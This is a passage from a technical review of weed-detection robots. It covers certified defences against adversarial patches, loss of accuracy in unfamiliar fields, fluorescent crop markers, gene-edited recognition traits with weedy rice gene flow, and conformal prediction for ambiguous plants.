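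For example, a patch beside a pigweed might make the model classify the plant as "crop". In the first round, two of the 36 masks each cover the whole patch and produce "weed", a third covers half of it and produces "soil", and the other 33 produce "crop". The "soil" mask fails the second round because one of the second masks hides the rest of the patch and changes the result to "weed". A mask that produced "weed" passes because the patch is already hidden, so further masks don't change the result. The defence therefore returns "weed", even though most first-round results were "crop".

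This works only if the model recognises the pigweed with parts of it covered. To certify an image, the defender takes a clean, labelled copy and tries every pair of masks. If the model is right every time, the proof goes through in three steps:

- The first round can't agree on a wrong answer, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right one.
- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round. Some second mask will hide the patch and produce the right answer, which breaks the agreement.
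- If the wrong answer has the majority, the right one is in the minority, and it passes the second round. The defence therefore never falls back on the wrong majority.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass this check. Even a cleverer attack can't push accuracy on the test images below that share unless it breaks the assumption about the patch's size, shape or number.

Xiang and colleagues' closest test to farming used Flowers-102, a collection of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. With the best of three models, their defence, PatchCleanser, correctly classified 99.6% of unaltered images and certified 98.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday things, the figures were 83.9% and 62.1%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, still describes it as the best certified defence for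 single-label classifiers.

The method would probably perform worse at weeding than the flower result suggests. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally lower for small objects, which a patch may cover entirely. The masks are larger than the patch, so one could easily hide a whole seedling in a wide view of the ground. Dividing the photograph into cells, as Jin and Han did, would make each plant larger relative to its image, but using 36 masks on each of their 48 cells would require 1,728 classifications per photograph before any second round.

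Processing time is already a problem for a fast-moving sprayer. On a single graphics card of the period, the defence took 672 milliseconds to process one image with 36 masks, while the undefended model took 17. A sprayer moving at 15 miles per hour travels 4.5 metres in 672 milliseconds. Using only four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds, or about half a metre of travel, but also cut certified accuracy on ImageNet from about 62% to 44%. Newer hardware would be faster, and several processors can work on the masks in parallel. A robot moving at walking pace or slower could probably use all 36 masks.

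Larger patterns weaken the guarantee too. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% against a square pattern covering 8% of the image and 20.5% against one covering a quarter. An attacker in a field could also use several patterns at once. The method can handle two, but its certified accuracy is lower than against a single pattern of the same total area. On an easier set of ten classes, it was 89.2% against two patterns covering 1% of the image each and 95.6% against one covering 2%.

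### Detectors trained to find patches

Gu and colleagues' system, Ad_YOLO+, adds "patch" to the classes that a YOLOv5 detector recognizes. They train the detector on ordinary pictures mixed with pictures in which a pattern covers 30% of an object's bounding box, so it learns to detect both the patch and the object behind it. Because the system doesn't cover anything up, it hides no more of the object than the patch already does.

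Ad_YOLO+ had an average precision of 71.4% for the target on attacked images, compared with 8.8% for an ordinary detector. The comparison is uneven because Ad_YOLO+ was built on the largest version of YOLOv5 and the ordinary detector was a much smaller one, but model size alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Ad_YOLO+ processed 18 images a second, which suits a moving machine much better than PatchCleanser's one or two. The tests used stored images and a simulator, with the patterns pasted in by software.

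Ad_YOLO+ is weak against unfamiliar patterns. Gu and colleagues report that it failed to detect patches designed with other image collections. They describe its accuracy as "provable", but the figures appear to be measurements under the attacks they tried, which are weaker evidence than PatchCleanser's proof. Someone who obtained Ad_YOLO+ could design a new pattern that both hides the object and avoids the "patch" label.

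*PAD* (2024) describes a defence that needs no training on examples of patches. On photographs of real printed patches designed to make detectors report objects that weren't there, it cut the attack's success rate to 2.27%. A rival method trained on the same collection of patches did only 0.1 percentage points better. The result is encouraging for ordinary use, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a pattern designed to evade the defence.

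For a weeder, a fast patch detector with no guarantee is probably more practical than PatchCleanser. The likely attacker is someone with a downloaded pattern and a printer, and an alert would at least prompt the farmer to check. PatchCleanser makes more sense where a single error would be very serious and the machine can wait for the result.

### When the whole plant is the deception

All these defences assume that the deception is confined to a limited area of the picture. Ryegrass that has evolved to resemble wheat violates that assumption, as would a crop plant dyed from top to bottom. Ad_YOLO+ has no patch to find. If PatchCleanser masks one leaf, the other leaves still look like wheat, so all 36 predictions are "wheat" and the defence accepts that label in the first round. A mask large enough to hide the whole deception would also hide the plant, leaving the model with a picture of soil.

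The proof doesn't cover good mimics. It shows that if the model correctly classifies an untampered picture, adding a patch won't change the answer. But the model misclassifies a good mimic even when the picture is untampered.

Masking could even help a weed that only partly resembles the crop. Suppose a barnyardgrass seedling looks like rice except for a red stem base, which is enough for an ordinary classifier to label it "weed". In PatchCleanser's first round, most masks leave the base visible and the classifier returns "weed", but one mask covers the base and the classifier returns "rice". The second round keeps that mask in place, so all 36 predictions are "rice". PatchCleanser then treats the red base as the attacker's patch, overrules the first-round majority and returns "rice", so the robot leaves the weed in the field.

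## Weed detectors that fail in unfamiliar fields

A weed detector can lose most of its accuracy when field conditions differ from those in its training photographs (distribution shift), even without any mimic or attacker. The soil may be a different colour, the camera higher, or the weeds older or of another species. For most farmers, these differences are probably a more likely cause of missed weeds than mimicry or sabotage.

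### Seven collections of weed photographs

Zdraveska, Spasev and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of YOLO-Based Weed Detection in Precision Agriculture*, measured the loss on seven public photo collections. One shows maize fields photographed from farm vehicles, another cotton weeds photographed with phones and digital cameras, and a third garden weeds. They trained a separate detector on each collection and tested it on all seven. The detectors were from YOLO26, a recent family fast enough for a moving machine.

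The collections used different labels. The cotton collection names 12 weed species, while others distinguish only crop from weed. For the transfer tests, the team gave every weed the single label "weed" and deleted the crop labels. The crop plants stayed in the pictures, so a box around a maize plant counted as a false alarm.

The weed detectors were tested seven times on familiar collections and 42 times on unfamiliar ones, with no extra training in between. Their average score fell from 0.603 on familiar collections to 0.148 on unfamiliar ones, a loss of about three quarters.

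### What the score measures

The score, mAP50:95, is a form of average precision and runs from 0 to 1. It accounts for correct detections, false alarms and how closely the detector's boxes match those drawn by human labellers. The agreement between two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The software calculates average precision ten times, raising the minimum agreement from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averages the results.

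If a labeller draws a tight box 10 centimetres square around a pigweed, a detector that learned from looser boxes might draw one 12 centimetres square around the same plant. The agreement is 100 / 144, or 0.69, so the detection counts in the first four calculations and fails in the other six, even though a sprayer would still hit the weed.

On familiar maize photographs, the small version of YOLO26 found 85% of the plants but scored only 0.59, so a score of 0.148 doesn't mean that the detectors found 15% of the weeds. Zdraveska and colleagues don't report the percentage of plants found in the unfamiliar collections, so their result can't be converted into a number of missed weeds.

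### The best and worst transfers

The best transfer score was 0.562, from a detector trained on five weed species photographed on fallow land and tested on a collection devoted to Palmer amaranth. The second best was 0.551, from a detector trained on the cotton weeds and tested on the same Palmer amaranth collection. Both training collections include Palmer amaranth, but even the better detector scored about a fifth lower than one trained on the Palmer amaranth collection itself.

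The other 40 transfers averaged only about 0.13. The detectors that transferred worst were trained on ACRE, a collection of maize and bean photographs taken by a wheeled robot, and on a collection of images of crop and weed seedlings grown in greenhouses and open fields.

### Different plants or different labels?

Some of the loss comes from how the images were labelled rather than from the plants. ACRE's boxes come from software that fitted the smallest possible rectangle around each outlined plant, while other labellers may have left a margin. The Palmer amaranth collection labels only that species, so if a detector finds another weed in a picture, the detection counts as a false alarm.

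The photographs also differ in scale. In the four collections whose detectors transferred best, pictures average fewer than three labelled plants. The seedling collection averages about 7, ACRE 57 and the maize collection 79. A detector trained only on pictures of one or two large weeds may do badly on pictures of dozens of small ones, even if the species are the same.

The score on familiar data may also be too high. Where a collection had no official training and test sets, the team split it at random, so photographs taken moments apart could end up in different sets. Jin and Han's bok choy test had a similar weakness.

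Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, removed several of these differences. They photographed weedy cotton from a drone, following the method an earlier team had used for soybeans in the same part of Mississippi. They also used a more forgiving score, mAP50, which accepts any box with an agreement of at least 0.50, so the loose box around the pigweed would pass.

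A detector trained on cotton scored 57.8% on soybeans, compared with 76.8% for one trained on soybeans. A detector trained on soybeans scored only 7.5% on cotton, compared with 37.4% for one trained on cotton. The soybean-trained detector thus lost four fifths of the achievable score, despite the shared method and the forgiving measure. Labelling differences probably explain part of the benchmark's drop, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it. A team could settle the question by relabelling all seven collections under a single set of rules and repeating the 42 transfers.

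### What extra photographs recovered

Zdraveska and colleagues also trained one detector on all seven collections together. Its average score was about 0.62, slightly above the specialised detectors' 0.603. The gain was uneven, as the score rose from 0.72 to 0.76 on Palmer amaranth but reached only 0.32 on ACRE.

The combined detector had trained on pictures from every collection in the test, so its apparent full recovery shows only that one model can learn seven kinds of field at once. Training on six collections and testing on the seventh would have given an estimate of how such a model would do in a kind of field it hadn't seen.

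A farmer with a new field might do better to label a few photographs from it. Prabhakar and colleagues tried this with image tiles cut from their drone photographs:

| Trained on → tested on | Detector trained on the tested field | No new labels | 25 labelled tiles | All available tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton → soybean | 76.8% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 84.9% |
| Cotton weeds seen from the ground → soybean | 76.8% | 6.0% | 65.4% | 84.9% |
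| Soybean → cotton | 37.4% | 7.5% | 9.4% | 35.1% |

In soybeans, a detector given 25 tiles matched one trained there from the start. Just five tiles raised the score in the second row from 6.0% to 40.9%. Five tiles can't cover much of a field's variety, but they can provide examples of how large the weeds are and how the labellers draw boxes, which may be most of what the detector lacked. In cotton, 25 tiles made almost no difference.

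The labelling effort was larger than 25 tiles, because the team used other labelled pictures from the new field to choose the best version of each detector. They also tried two methods that adapt a detector using unlabelled pictures of the new field. These helped in some pairings but reduced the cotton detector's score on soybeans from 57.8% to 50.3% with one method and 42.8% with the other.

### Shadows taken for vegetation

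A test score can show that a model fails, but not why. *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions*, a study from James Cook University in Australia, investigates why models fail in sugarcane infested with Guinea grass. Both plants are tall grasses, and some of the paddocks were dark, with strong and irregular shadows.

The team cut each photograph into quarters and trained a classifier to detect whether a quarter contained Guinea grass. It reached an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of weeds found with the share of alarms that are correct. The researchers then used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the model's classification. They report that the colour often fell on high-contrast shadows or background texture instead of the leaves, but they give no count.

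The team responded by switching from a classifier to a detector, which has to draw a box around each plant, and by adding some of their 10,000 unlabelled photographs. A first detector, the teacher, labelled these photographs. The team kept the labels with reasonably high confidence and trained a second detector, the student, on both the human and machine labels.

| Measure | Human labels only | Human and machine labels |
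|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of plants found) | 77.1% | 78.2% |
| Precision (share of boxes that are correct) | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| mAP50 | 80.7% | 82.8% |
| mAP50:95 | 54.3% | 52.9% |

The study's discussion reports a gain in recall of about three percentage points, but its results show a gain of 1.1. Even the smaller gain is doubtful, because one or two plants could account for all of it. The labelled photographs contained 632 Guinea grass plants, and the team set aside a tenth of the photographs for testing, so the test probably included about 63 of the plants.

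The study doesn't repeat the Grad-CAM check on the detectors, so it is unclear whether the student still relied on shadows. The student may have, because any shadow that the teacher labelled as grass with high confidence went into the student's training set as grass.

### The same weed at another age

A field can become unfamiliar to a detector within one season as its weeds grow. Coleman found in his thesis that detectors were only moderately able to recognise growth stages missing from their training data, and only when those stages looked like ones that were included.

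In *Multi-growth stage plant recognition*, Coleman, Kutugata and colleagues (2023) labelled 5,026 Palmer amaranth plants in Texas cotton by growth stage, from seedlings to bushy flowering plants, and trained 26 versions of YOLO to detect them. The best mAP50:95 was 67% when the detector only had to find the weed, and 47% when it also had to identify which of eight growth stages the plant was in. Much of that gap would not matter to a sprayer, which treats budding and flowering plants alike.

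The seedling results matter more, since farmers want to kill weeds early. The detectors scored 27% at best on seedlings, compared with 66% on bushy flowering plants, and often confused seedlings with small grasses. Detectors trained on a single growth stage mostly responded to neighbouring stages as well, and one trained on seedlings also picked up plants with up to six leaves. A manufacturer that collected its photographs early in the season could therefore sell a detector that overlooks older plants of the same species.

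Image resolution had a large effect on detection of the smallest plants. With pictures 320 pixels wide instead of 1,600, the share of seedlings that one large model detected fell from 56% to 6%, while the share of flowering plants fell only from 68% to 63%. Mounting a camera too high could reduce detection in the same way, even with the same plants and model.

### Ragweed, blueberries and the limits of a region

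Lynn Sosnoskie, a weed scientist at Cornell, has described a system that kept missing common ragweed outside the region where it was trained. This is one person's account, without figures, but consistently missing one species could quickly change the mix of weeds in a field. A weed that the machine never kills has the same advantage as a perfect crop mimic, even if it looks nothing like the crop. If ragweed makes up 1 in 100 weed seedlings, and the machine kills 95% of every other species but no ragweed, ragweed will be about 17% of the survivors after one pass.

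Moving a machine to a different crop can also make it hit plants it should spare. Besançon and Sosnoskie's *From Conventional to Connected* describes trials of a sprayer that shines blue light on the ground and sprays wherever chlorophyll glows in response. It injured grapevines less than ordinary spraying along the row did, but it injured blueberries more, especially early in the season, because it sprayed the new shoots that the bushes need to renew themselves. The sensor has no trained image model and worked as designed. Its designers had assumed that anything green near the base of the crop is unwanted, which was true in the vineyard but not in the blueberries.

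These machines do not always fail in unfamiliar conditions. Rutgers' *Artificial intelligence-guided technology could replace herbicides on East Coast farms* covers East Coast field trials in which a laser weeder from a Seattle company controlled weeds as well as conventional herbicides did. The company may well have had photographs from similar farms by then, so the trials don't show how well the machine would work without them.

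### Accidental failure and deliberate deception

A model that misclassifies shadows as vegetation could waste herbicide on bare soil on a sunny afternoon. Someone who knew of this weakness could cause the same error on purpose by laying dark material on the ground. Reliance on incidental cues can thus lead to both accidental and deliberately caused errors, and removing a bad cue may reduce both.

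A detector that works well in new fields may still be fooled by an attacker. Photographs from many farms train a model to handle variation found on farms, such as red soil, wet leaves and low sun. An attacker can search for a pattern that almost never occurs by chance, so photographs from more ordinary farms wouldn't provide examples of it.

Resistance to attack would not guarantee good results in a new field either. Adversarial training covers only small changes to the photographs a model already has, and these are too small to turn a picture of pigweed into one of ragweed. It also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, which could make results in an unfamiliar field even worse.

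These arguments rest on how the methods work. None of the field studies above tested its detectors under attack. A direct test would rank a dozen weed detectors by their scores in unfamiliar fields and again by their scores under attack, then compare the rankings.

### What a buyer should ask to see tested

Fruit Growers News (2026) quotes Brett Goodwin of Carbon Robotics as saying that a LaserWeeder can start weeding immediately in a field or crop it has never been in before. A buyer should ask for results from farms that supplied no training photographs, preferably in the same district and with the same weeds.

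Average precision, even when measured on such farms, is not enough to show whether a machine will treat the weeds it detects. It depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, while the machine acts on a fixed score threshold. If every pigweed that scored 0.95 at home scored 0.85 in the new field, and all other scores fell without changing the ranking, average precision would stay the same. But a machine with a threshold of 0.9 would leave all those pigweeds standing. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under distribution shift, lists calibration, the match between confidence and true probability, among three properties that adaptation to new conditions must preserve.

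Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial Sprayer Efficiency for Application Success on Targeted Weeds*, offer a better model for a test. They marked 7,971 weeds with numbered stakes in corn, cotton and soybean fields in five US states, recorded the species and size of each, and added blue dye to the herbicide. After the See & Spray system passed, they checked each plant for dye. From these counts they estimated that the system sprayed 91% of pigweeds 2.5 centimetres tall and wide growing between soybean rows at its highest sensitivity, 73% at medium and 53% at the lowest.

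This study still doesn't give a buyer enough information. Its analysis pools the sites, so the average could hide a failure in one state. It counts missed weeds but not crop plants hit by mistake, which matter far more with a laser or a hoe. Wide spray patterns probably wetted some weeds that the cameras had missed, an advantage that a laser wouldn't have. John Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for the work, which tested a 2022 version of the machine that has since been updated. Because updates can make results worse, the buyer should ask whether the manufacturer repeats its field tests after each one.

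A grower can run a small version of the test during a demonstration, using stakes and, for a sprayer, dye. The grower should stake about 60 plants of the most worrying species, at the size they will be when the machine normally arrives, and run the machine at the setting the farm intends to use. Ten plants would be too few, because a machine that misses 5% of ragweed has a 60% chance of treating all 10, compared with about a 5% chance of treating all 60, assuming the misses are independent.

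## Crops marked or bred so that machines can recognise them

A grower who can't be sure how well a detector will work in a new field can also change the crop. The grower knows at planting which plants are the crop. If each one carried a mark that a camera could read, the machine could spare the marked plants and remove everything else. Engineers and weed scientists at the University of California, Davis, have tried attaching the mark to seedlings, and biologists at the University of Copenhagen propose encoding it in the crop's genes.

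### Painted straws and ultraviolet lamps

The Davis team calls its method crop signalling. *Crop signalling* (Raja, Slaughter and colleagues, 2019) describes four kinds of sign: physical labels, paint on the plant, dyes that the plant absorbs, and fluorescent proteins. The team tried all four indoors but only the labels and paint in fields.

Kennedy, Fennimore and colleagues (2019), in *Crop signal markers facilitate crop detection and weed removal*, made plant labels by coating clear biodegradable drinking straws, 24 centimetres long, with green or orange fluorescent paint. They stood the straws beside tomato seedlings in nursery trays, and the transplanter set each seedling and its straw in the ground together. They also marked seedlings directly by spraying them with diluted fluorescent paint, either in the trays or from a nozzle on the transplanter.

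The weeding machine reads these marks as follows:

1. It pulls a dark chamber along the row at 3.2 kilometres an hour. Twelve ultraviolet lamps inside make the paint glow.
2. A camera photographs the glow from above, while six mirrors give it side views. If a weed hides the mark from one angle, another mirror may still show it.
3. Software calculates the position of the mark, and a sensor on a wheel tracks how far the machine has moved since the photograph.
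4. Two knives, set about 2 centimetres deep, stay closed to uproot whatever grows in the row. They open to pass each marked plant and then close again.

The software does not need to learn what a tomato looks like, so a new soil colour or an unusual growth stage should not cause errors. Raja and colleagues report that robots using crop signalling recognised 99.7% of crop plants among dense weeds and misidentified no weeds as crop. On a hectare with 17,000 tomato plants, roughly the density in the Davis trials, about 50 crop plants would go unrecognised and be treated as weeds.

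### What the field trials compared

Between 2016 and 2018 the team ran eight trials in tomato and six in lettuce. It compared the new machine with a standard cultivator:

| Crop and machine | Weeds left per square metre | Hand weeding afterwards, hours per hectare | Marketable yield, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, marked plants | 11.2 | 19.2 | 49.5 |
| Tomato, standard cultivator | 113.2 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
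| Lettuce, marked plants | 18.0 | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| Lettuce, standard cultivator | 52.8 | 72.0 | 38.0 |

The machine left 90% fewer weeds than the standard cultivator in tomato and 66% fewer in lettuce, and nearly halved the hand weeding. But these percentages are weak evidence of the marks' value, because the trials compared weeding inside the row with not weeding there. The standard cultivator leaves a band 15 centimetres wide along the row untouched to protect the crop, and the team counted weeds in a band of almost exactly that width. The trials did not include a machine that worked inside the row without marks, which might have done nearly as well.

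The difference between the crops arises because the knives avoid a zone of about 2 centimetres around each mark, leaving any weeds in it, and a hectare of lettuce has many more plants to protect than a hectare of tomatoes.

None of the yield differences was statistically significant. Tomato yields with the new machine were 12% lower in 2017, the year shown in the table, and about 9% higher in 2018. The published results don't include a count of the crop plants the knives killed, which would be a more sensitive test of safety than yield.

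*Automated Weeding in Lettuce and Tomato Using a Crop Marking System* (Fennimore, 2020) roughly compares marked crops with unmarked ones. Hand weeding cost $88 an acre after crop signalling and $100 after the Steketee IC and the Robovator, which find the crop from the pattern of its rows, so the marks saved about $12 an acre in labour. With the cost of the machines included, crop signalling came to $345 an acre, compared with $318 and $372 for the two commercial weeders and $161 for traditional weeding.

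Kennedy (2018), in *Weed Removal Efficacy and Labor Implications of an Intelligent Cultivator*, is more optimistic, and calculates that the machine pays for itself on farms with more than 24 hectares of lettuce, at one crop a year, or 86 hectares of tomatoes. The formula leaves out the machine's running costs and the cost of straws or paint. The tomato figure also seems to be wrong, because it uses an annual equipment cost of $26,154, while an earlier table gives $13,654. The lower cost would reduce the break-even area to about 44 hectares. Kennedy also warns that most of the test fields were much weedier than conventional commercial fields, so conventional farms might save less, though organic farms often have as many weeds as the test fields.

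### A dye that travels with the seed

Straws and paint suit crops that are started in nursery trays. In the lettuce trials with straws, the team had to push each straw into the ground by hand. Kennedy and colleagues put the planting density at about 91,000 lettuces per hectare. At three seconds a straw, marking a hectare would take 76 hours, more than twice the 32 hours of hand weeding that the machine saved.

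A mark inside the seed coat would avoid this work. UC Weed Science described an early plan for a coating that would make seedlings glow faintly as they emerged, especially useful in densely sown spinach and baby lettuce. According to Kennedy's thesis, such a dye must move from the roots to the leaves, glow strongly enough for a camera to detect it in five milliseconds, and be approved for food crops. By 2018 the team had found no compound that met all these conditions.

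Rhodamine B, a fluorescent dye, meets some of the requirements for a crop marker. Kennedy and colleagues describe an experiment in which it moved from the coats of bean seeds into the stems and leaves, and a camera could then tell the beans from burning nettle. Sunlight gradually destroys the dye, but *Systemic crop signaling for automatic recognition* (2020), which sets out a project plan for lettuce and tomato, predicts that it will remain detectable after 27 days of full sun. That would probably be long enough for the first weeding, but regulators might not accept the dye in a salad crop.

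### Crops edited to look different

The Copenhagen proposal concerns crops that mostly don't exist yet. Many wild plants tolerate drought, heat or poor soil better than today's crops. Geneticists now know many of the genes that early farmers unknowingly selected, so they could quickly produce a new crop by editing the same genes in a wild plant. This process is called de novo domestication. Plantae's *De novo domestication* gives flowering time, seed size and the shedding of ripe seed as examples of traits to edit.

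The unedited wild plant would then be a weed of the new crop. Unlike wheat and ryegrass, which are different species, the two would differ in only a handful of genes, most of which affect the plant late in life. They might look the same as seedlings, which is when a robot would need to tell them apart. A herbicide that killed one would also kill the other, unless the breeders added resistance to the crop.

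Correia, Najafi and Palmgren therefore propose, in *De novo domestication* (2024), that breeders also edit in a trait that weeding robots can recognise. *Making crops colorful for easier weeding by robots* (2024) summarises the options. The crop could make more anthocyanin, the pigment of blueberries, or more carotenoid, the pigment of carrots. Its leaves could have more or fewer lobes than the wild plant's. A distinctive seed colour or shape would make the harvest easier to sort, and would have helped lentil growers separate flat-seeded vetch from their crop.

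The changes may be modest. In the Nautilus article *Color-Coding Crops for Climate Change* (2024), Michael Palmgren said that an all-blue plant would probably photosynthesise badly, so the team was looking at stem colour and small hairs instead. The robot might use a spectrometer, which measures light at many wavelengths. Palmgren also said that people might not be able to see the difference at all.

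In 2024 this was a proposal without a plant to test, and its proponents wanted research on whether the pigments would weaken the crop. Meanwhile, the tools are developing. *Integrating genome editing with omics, artificial intelligence and advanced farming technologies* (Bradbury, Clapp and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to combine gene editing with robotics, and lists regulation among the obstacles. It estimates that breeding a new crop line conventionally takes about 7 to 12 years. Gene editing can shorten this, but changing a crop's stem colour will still take longer than updating a recognition model.

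### How a mark can be lost, spilled or copied

Weeds can't inherit a marker that is applied to the crop, such as a straw or paint. If a painted lettuce pollinates a wild one, the offspring have no paint. A farmer who suspects a problem can also switch from green paint to orange the next season. Weeds could in principle evolve a similar glow without crossing with the crop, as barnyardgrass evolved to resemble rice. But they would need to glow the right colour under ultraviolet light, which seems a much bigger step than evolving narrower leaves or a green stem base.

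A more ordinary danger is that the crop loses its mark. If the paint comes off a tomato plant, the machine treats the plant as a weed. According to Fennimore's slides, the paint washes off before the crop matures. That is good for the buyer, but the paint must last until weeding, which meant three to four weeks in the tomato trials. The team irrigated those plots through furrows, so the water ran between the plants instead of over them. Overhead sprinklers or a wet spring would be a harder test. If rain washed the paint off 5% of the 17,000 plants on a hectare, the machine would uproot about 850 tomato plants.

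Paint can also end up on weeds. This is less likely when a nozzle on the transplanter applies it, because few weeds have emerged in the freshly worked soil and those that come up later are unpainted. Spraying in the nursery is riskier, because any weeds in the tray get the same coat as the seedlings. Similarly, a factory that coats crop seed would also coat any weed seeds that the cleaning machinery had failed to remove. Vetch seeds that passed for lentils would grow into glowing plants, and the robot would protect them. Selection could then favour weeds whose seeds resemble the crop's, even though the robot does not inspect seeds.

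The mark is easy to copy. The Davis team bought its paint from ordinary suppliers, including a maker of theatrical paint. A vandal walking at a metre a second could paint a stripe down a 100-metre row in under two minutes, whereas printed patterns would take hours to place. The knives would probably stay open along much of the row, although a machine that expected a plant only every 30 centimetres might ignore some of the stripe. The farmer could then hoe the weeds left in the row. To make the machine kill the crop, the vandal would have to clean or cover the plants one at a time, which would take longer than cutting them down with a hoe.

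Growers' preferences could make such tampering harder to notice. Kennedy and colleagues report that growers want produce to look normal, so the ideal mark would be invisible except at particular wavelengths. A farmer walking the rows would then need a lamp to see a forged mark or notice a missing one.

### What weedy rice took from the crop

An edited trait doesn't wash off, and it reappears every season at no cost to the grower. But pollen can carry it to the weeds. A useful gene from cultivated rice has already spread quickly this way in the southern United States.

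Weedy rice belongs to the same species as the crop, so a herbicide that kills it would normally kill the crop too. In 2002 seed companies introduced Clearfield rice, which resists a group of herbicides called imidazolinones. A farmer could spray the whole field and kill only the weedy plants. The two main strains of weedy rice had crossed with the crop at a rate below 1%, but farmers reported resistant weedy rice as early as 2004. By 2010, 80% of the weedy plants sampled in one study were resistant and carried the crop's version of the gene.

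In *Genomic revolution of US weedy rice*, Wedger, Roma-Burgos and Olsen (2022) sequenced the genomes of 48 weedy rice plants collected from five Arkansas fields in 2018, and found that 44 descended from crosses between crop and weed. They then applied herbicide to seedlings grown from each plant. At least some resistance appeared in 46 of the 48 lines, including 17 of the 19 from fields that had grown rice without the resistance trait. Five fields in one county are a small sample, though Wedger and colleagues argue that weedy rice differs little across the region.

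The rest of the genome matters as much for a recognition trait. A first cross between crop and weed gets half its DNA from each. Later generations would have stayed near half on average if nothing had favoured either side, but the descendants of the two strains were 74% and 69% weed. Descendants of the more common strain kept a large block of crop DNA around the resistance gene, which protected them from the herbicide, but became more like weeds elsewhere in the genome.

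A stem colour that saves a plant from a robot would probably spread in the same way. Suppose crossing with the crop gives 1 weed seedling in 1,000 the crop's colour, the colour then breeds true, and the robot spares 95% of coloured plants but only 5% of the others. The odds that a weed is coloured rise 19-fold each generation, so over three generations the coloured share goes from 0.1% to about 2%, then 27%, then 87%. Buried seed would slow this, as it would for any mimic.

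Breeders could also slow the colour's spread to weeds by choosing a gene that changes a plant's colour only when the plant has two edited copies. A first-generation hybrid between the crop and a weed would have one copy and still look like a weed, so the robot would usually kill it. If a hybrid survived and fertilised itself, a quarter of its offspring would have two copies and show the colour. This choice of gene would therefore delay the spread by a generation or two but not prevent it.

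New crops need a recognition trait because their weeds are their own wild parents, but such close relatives should also cross easily, which could pass the trait to the weeds. Some of the proposed traits might help weeds even where no robots are used. *Making crops colorful for easier weeding by robots* mentions that anthocyanin is associated with resistance to grazing animals, fungi and bacteria, which is useful in a crop but undesirable in a weed that inherits it.

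Rice also shows that preventing crosses would not be enough. Four of the 48 plants were resistant with no sign of crop ancestry. Two carried a mutation already present at low frequency in older weedy rice, and the other two seem to have acquired the crop's mutation independently.

Even so, Clearfield rice greatly reduced weedy rice infestations, according to Wedger and colleagues, and herbicide-tolerant rice is still reaching new growers. In July 2026 India's agricultural research council demonstrated a tolerant variety to farmers as a way to control weedy rice, according to ICAR's *Field Day on Weedy Rice Management under DSR Organized at Dungariya* (2026). A recognition trait might likewise work well in a new crop for some years, but Arkansas Agricultural Experiment Station's *Research Tackles Ever-Evolving Problem of Weedy Rice* notes that a problem may appear only after crop and weed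 have crossed for several years.

### When one cue decides everything

A ryegrass plant may have to match wheat in leaf width, colour and posture to fool an ordinary classifier, but the Davis machine detects only paint. It would spare a painted thistle, or a straw whose tomato had died, along with any weeds around it. Its near-perfect detection rate holds only while every crop plant has a mark and no weed does, and one storm or one contaminated batch of seed could change that across a whole field.

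Robots that recognise edited crops could develop the same dependence without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train an image model on photographs in which every crop plant has a purple stem and no weed does. Colour alone separates the two classes, so the model would probably learn little about leaf shape. It would score very well on new photographs from the same farms until purple-stemmed weeds appeared. The model would then classify those weeds as crops with high confidence, so the robot would spare them even with a cautious threshold.

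Engineers could make the robot less reliant on stem colour by adding photographs of crop plants without the colour and weeds with it to the training set. Breeders could produce these weeds before releasing the crop by crossing it with its wild relative and growing several generations. They would then run the robot over the coloured offspring. If it spared nearly all of them, it would be relying on stem colour alone to tell crop from weed, and the farmer would need another way to kill weeds that acquired the colour.

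## Withholding action and adding evidence when a plant is ambiguous

A weed that has picked up an edited crop's stem colour, or a ryegrass seedling with unusually wheat-like leaves, may get nearly equal scores for crop and weed. A machine that acts on the higher score treats this plant the same as one whose scores are far apart. It could instead label the plant "crop or weed" and take no action, take another image or use another sensor.

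Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025) tested one way of doing this in *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any trained model's scores into sets of plausible classes and limits how often a set leaves out the right one. Three of the five researchers worked at EXXACT Robotics, the French company that collected the photographs.

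### From one answer to a set of answers

The method needs a calibration set, which consists of labelled plants that the model did not see in training. Engineers then take these steps:

1. Score each calibration plant by how badly the model did on its correct class. The simplest score is 1 minus the confidence in that class, so a weed with a weed confidence of 0.93 scores 0.07.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose one as the cut-off.
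3. For a new plant, work out the score that each class would have if it were correct, and keep every class that scores no higher than the cut-off.

With n calibration plants and an error target of α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 plants and a target of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90. A new plant brings the number of scores to 100. If nothing sets it apart from the others, the score of its correct class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and passing the cut-off.

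If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, a class stays in the set when its confidence is at least 0.30. A pigweed with confidences of 0.93 for weed and 0.07 for crop gets the set "weed", while a seedling with 0.60 and 0.40 gets "crop or weed". A very accurate model might have a score cut-off of 0.35, which requires a confidence of at least 0.65. The same seedling would then get an empty set, which the machine should also treat as ambiguous.

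### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that

P(the correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the new plant is exchangeable with the calibration plants. This means that shuffling all the plants together would not change the probabilities, so nothing about the new one marks it as coming later or from somewhere else. The model doesn't have to be good. A poor one still meets the target but produces more ambiguous sets.

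The 90% is an average over plants, so the machine can reach it while failing on every plant of one species. If the sets leave out "weed" for every ragweed plant, and ragweed makes up 5% of the weeds, the machine can still reach 90% by getting about 95% of the others right. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration plants, the true coverage for a particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

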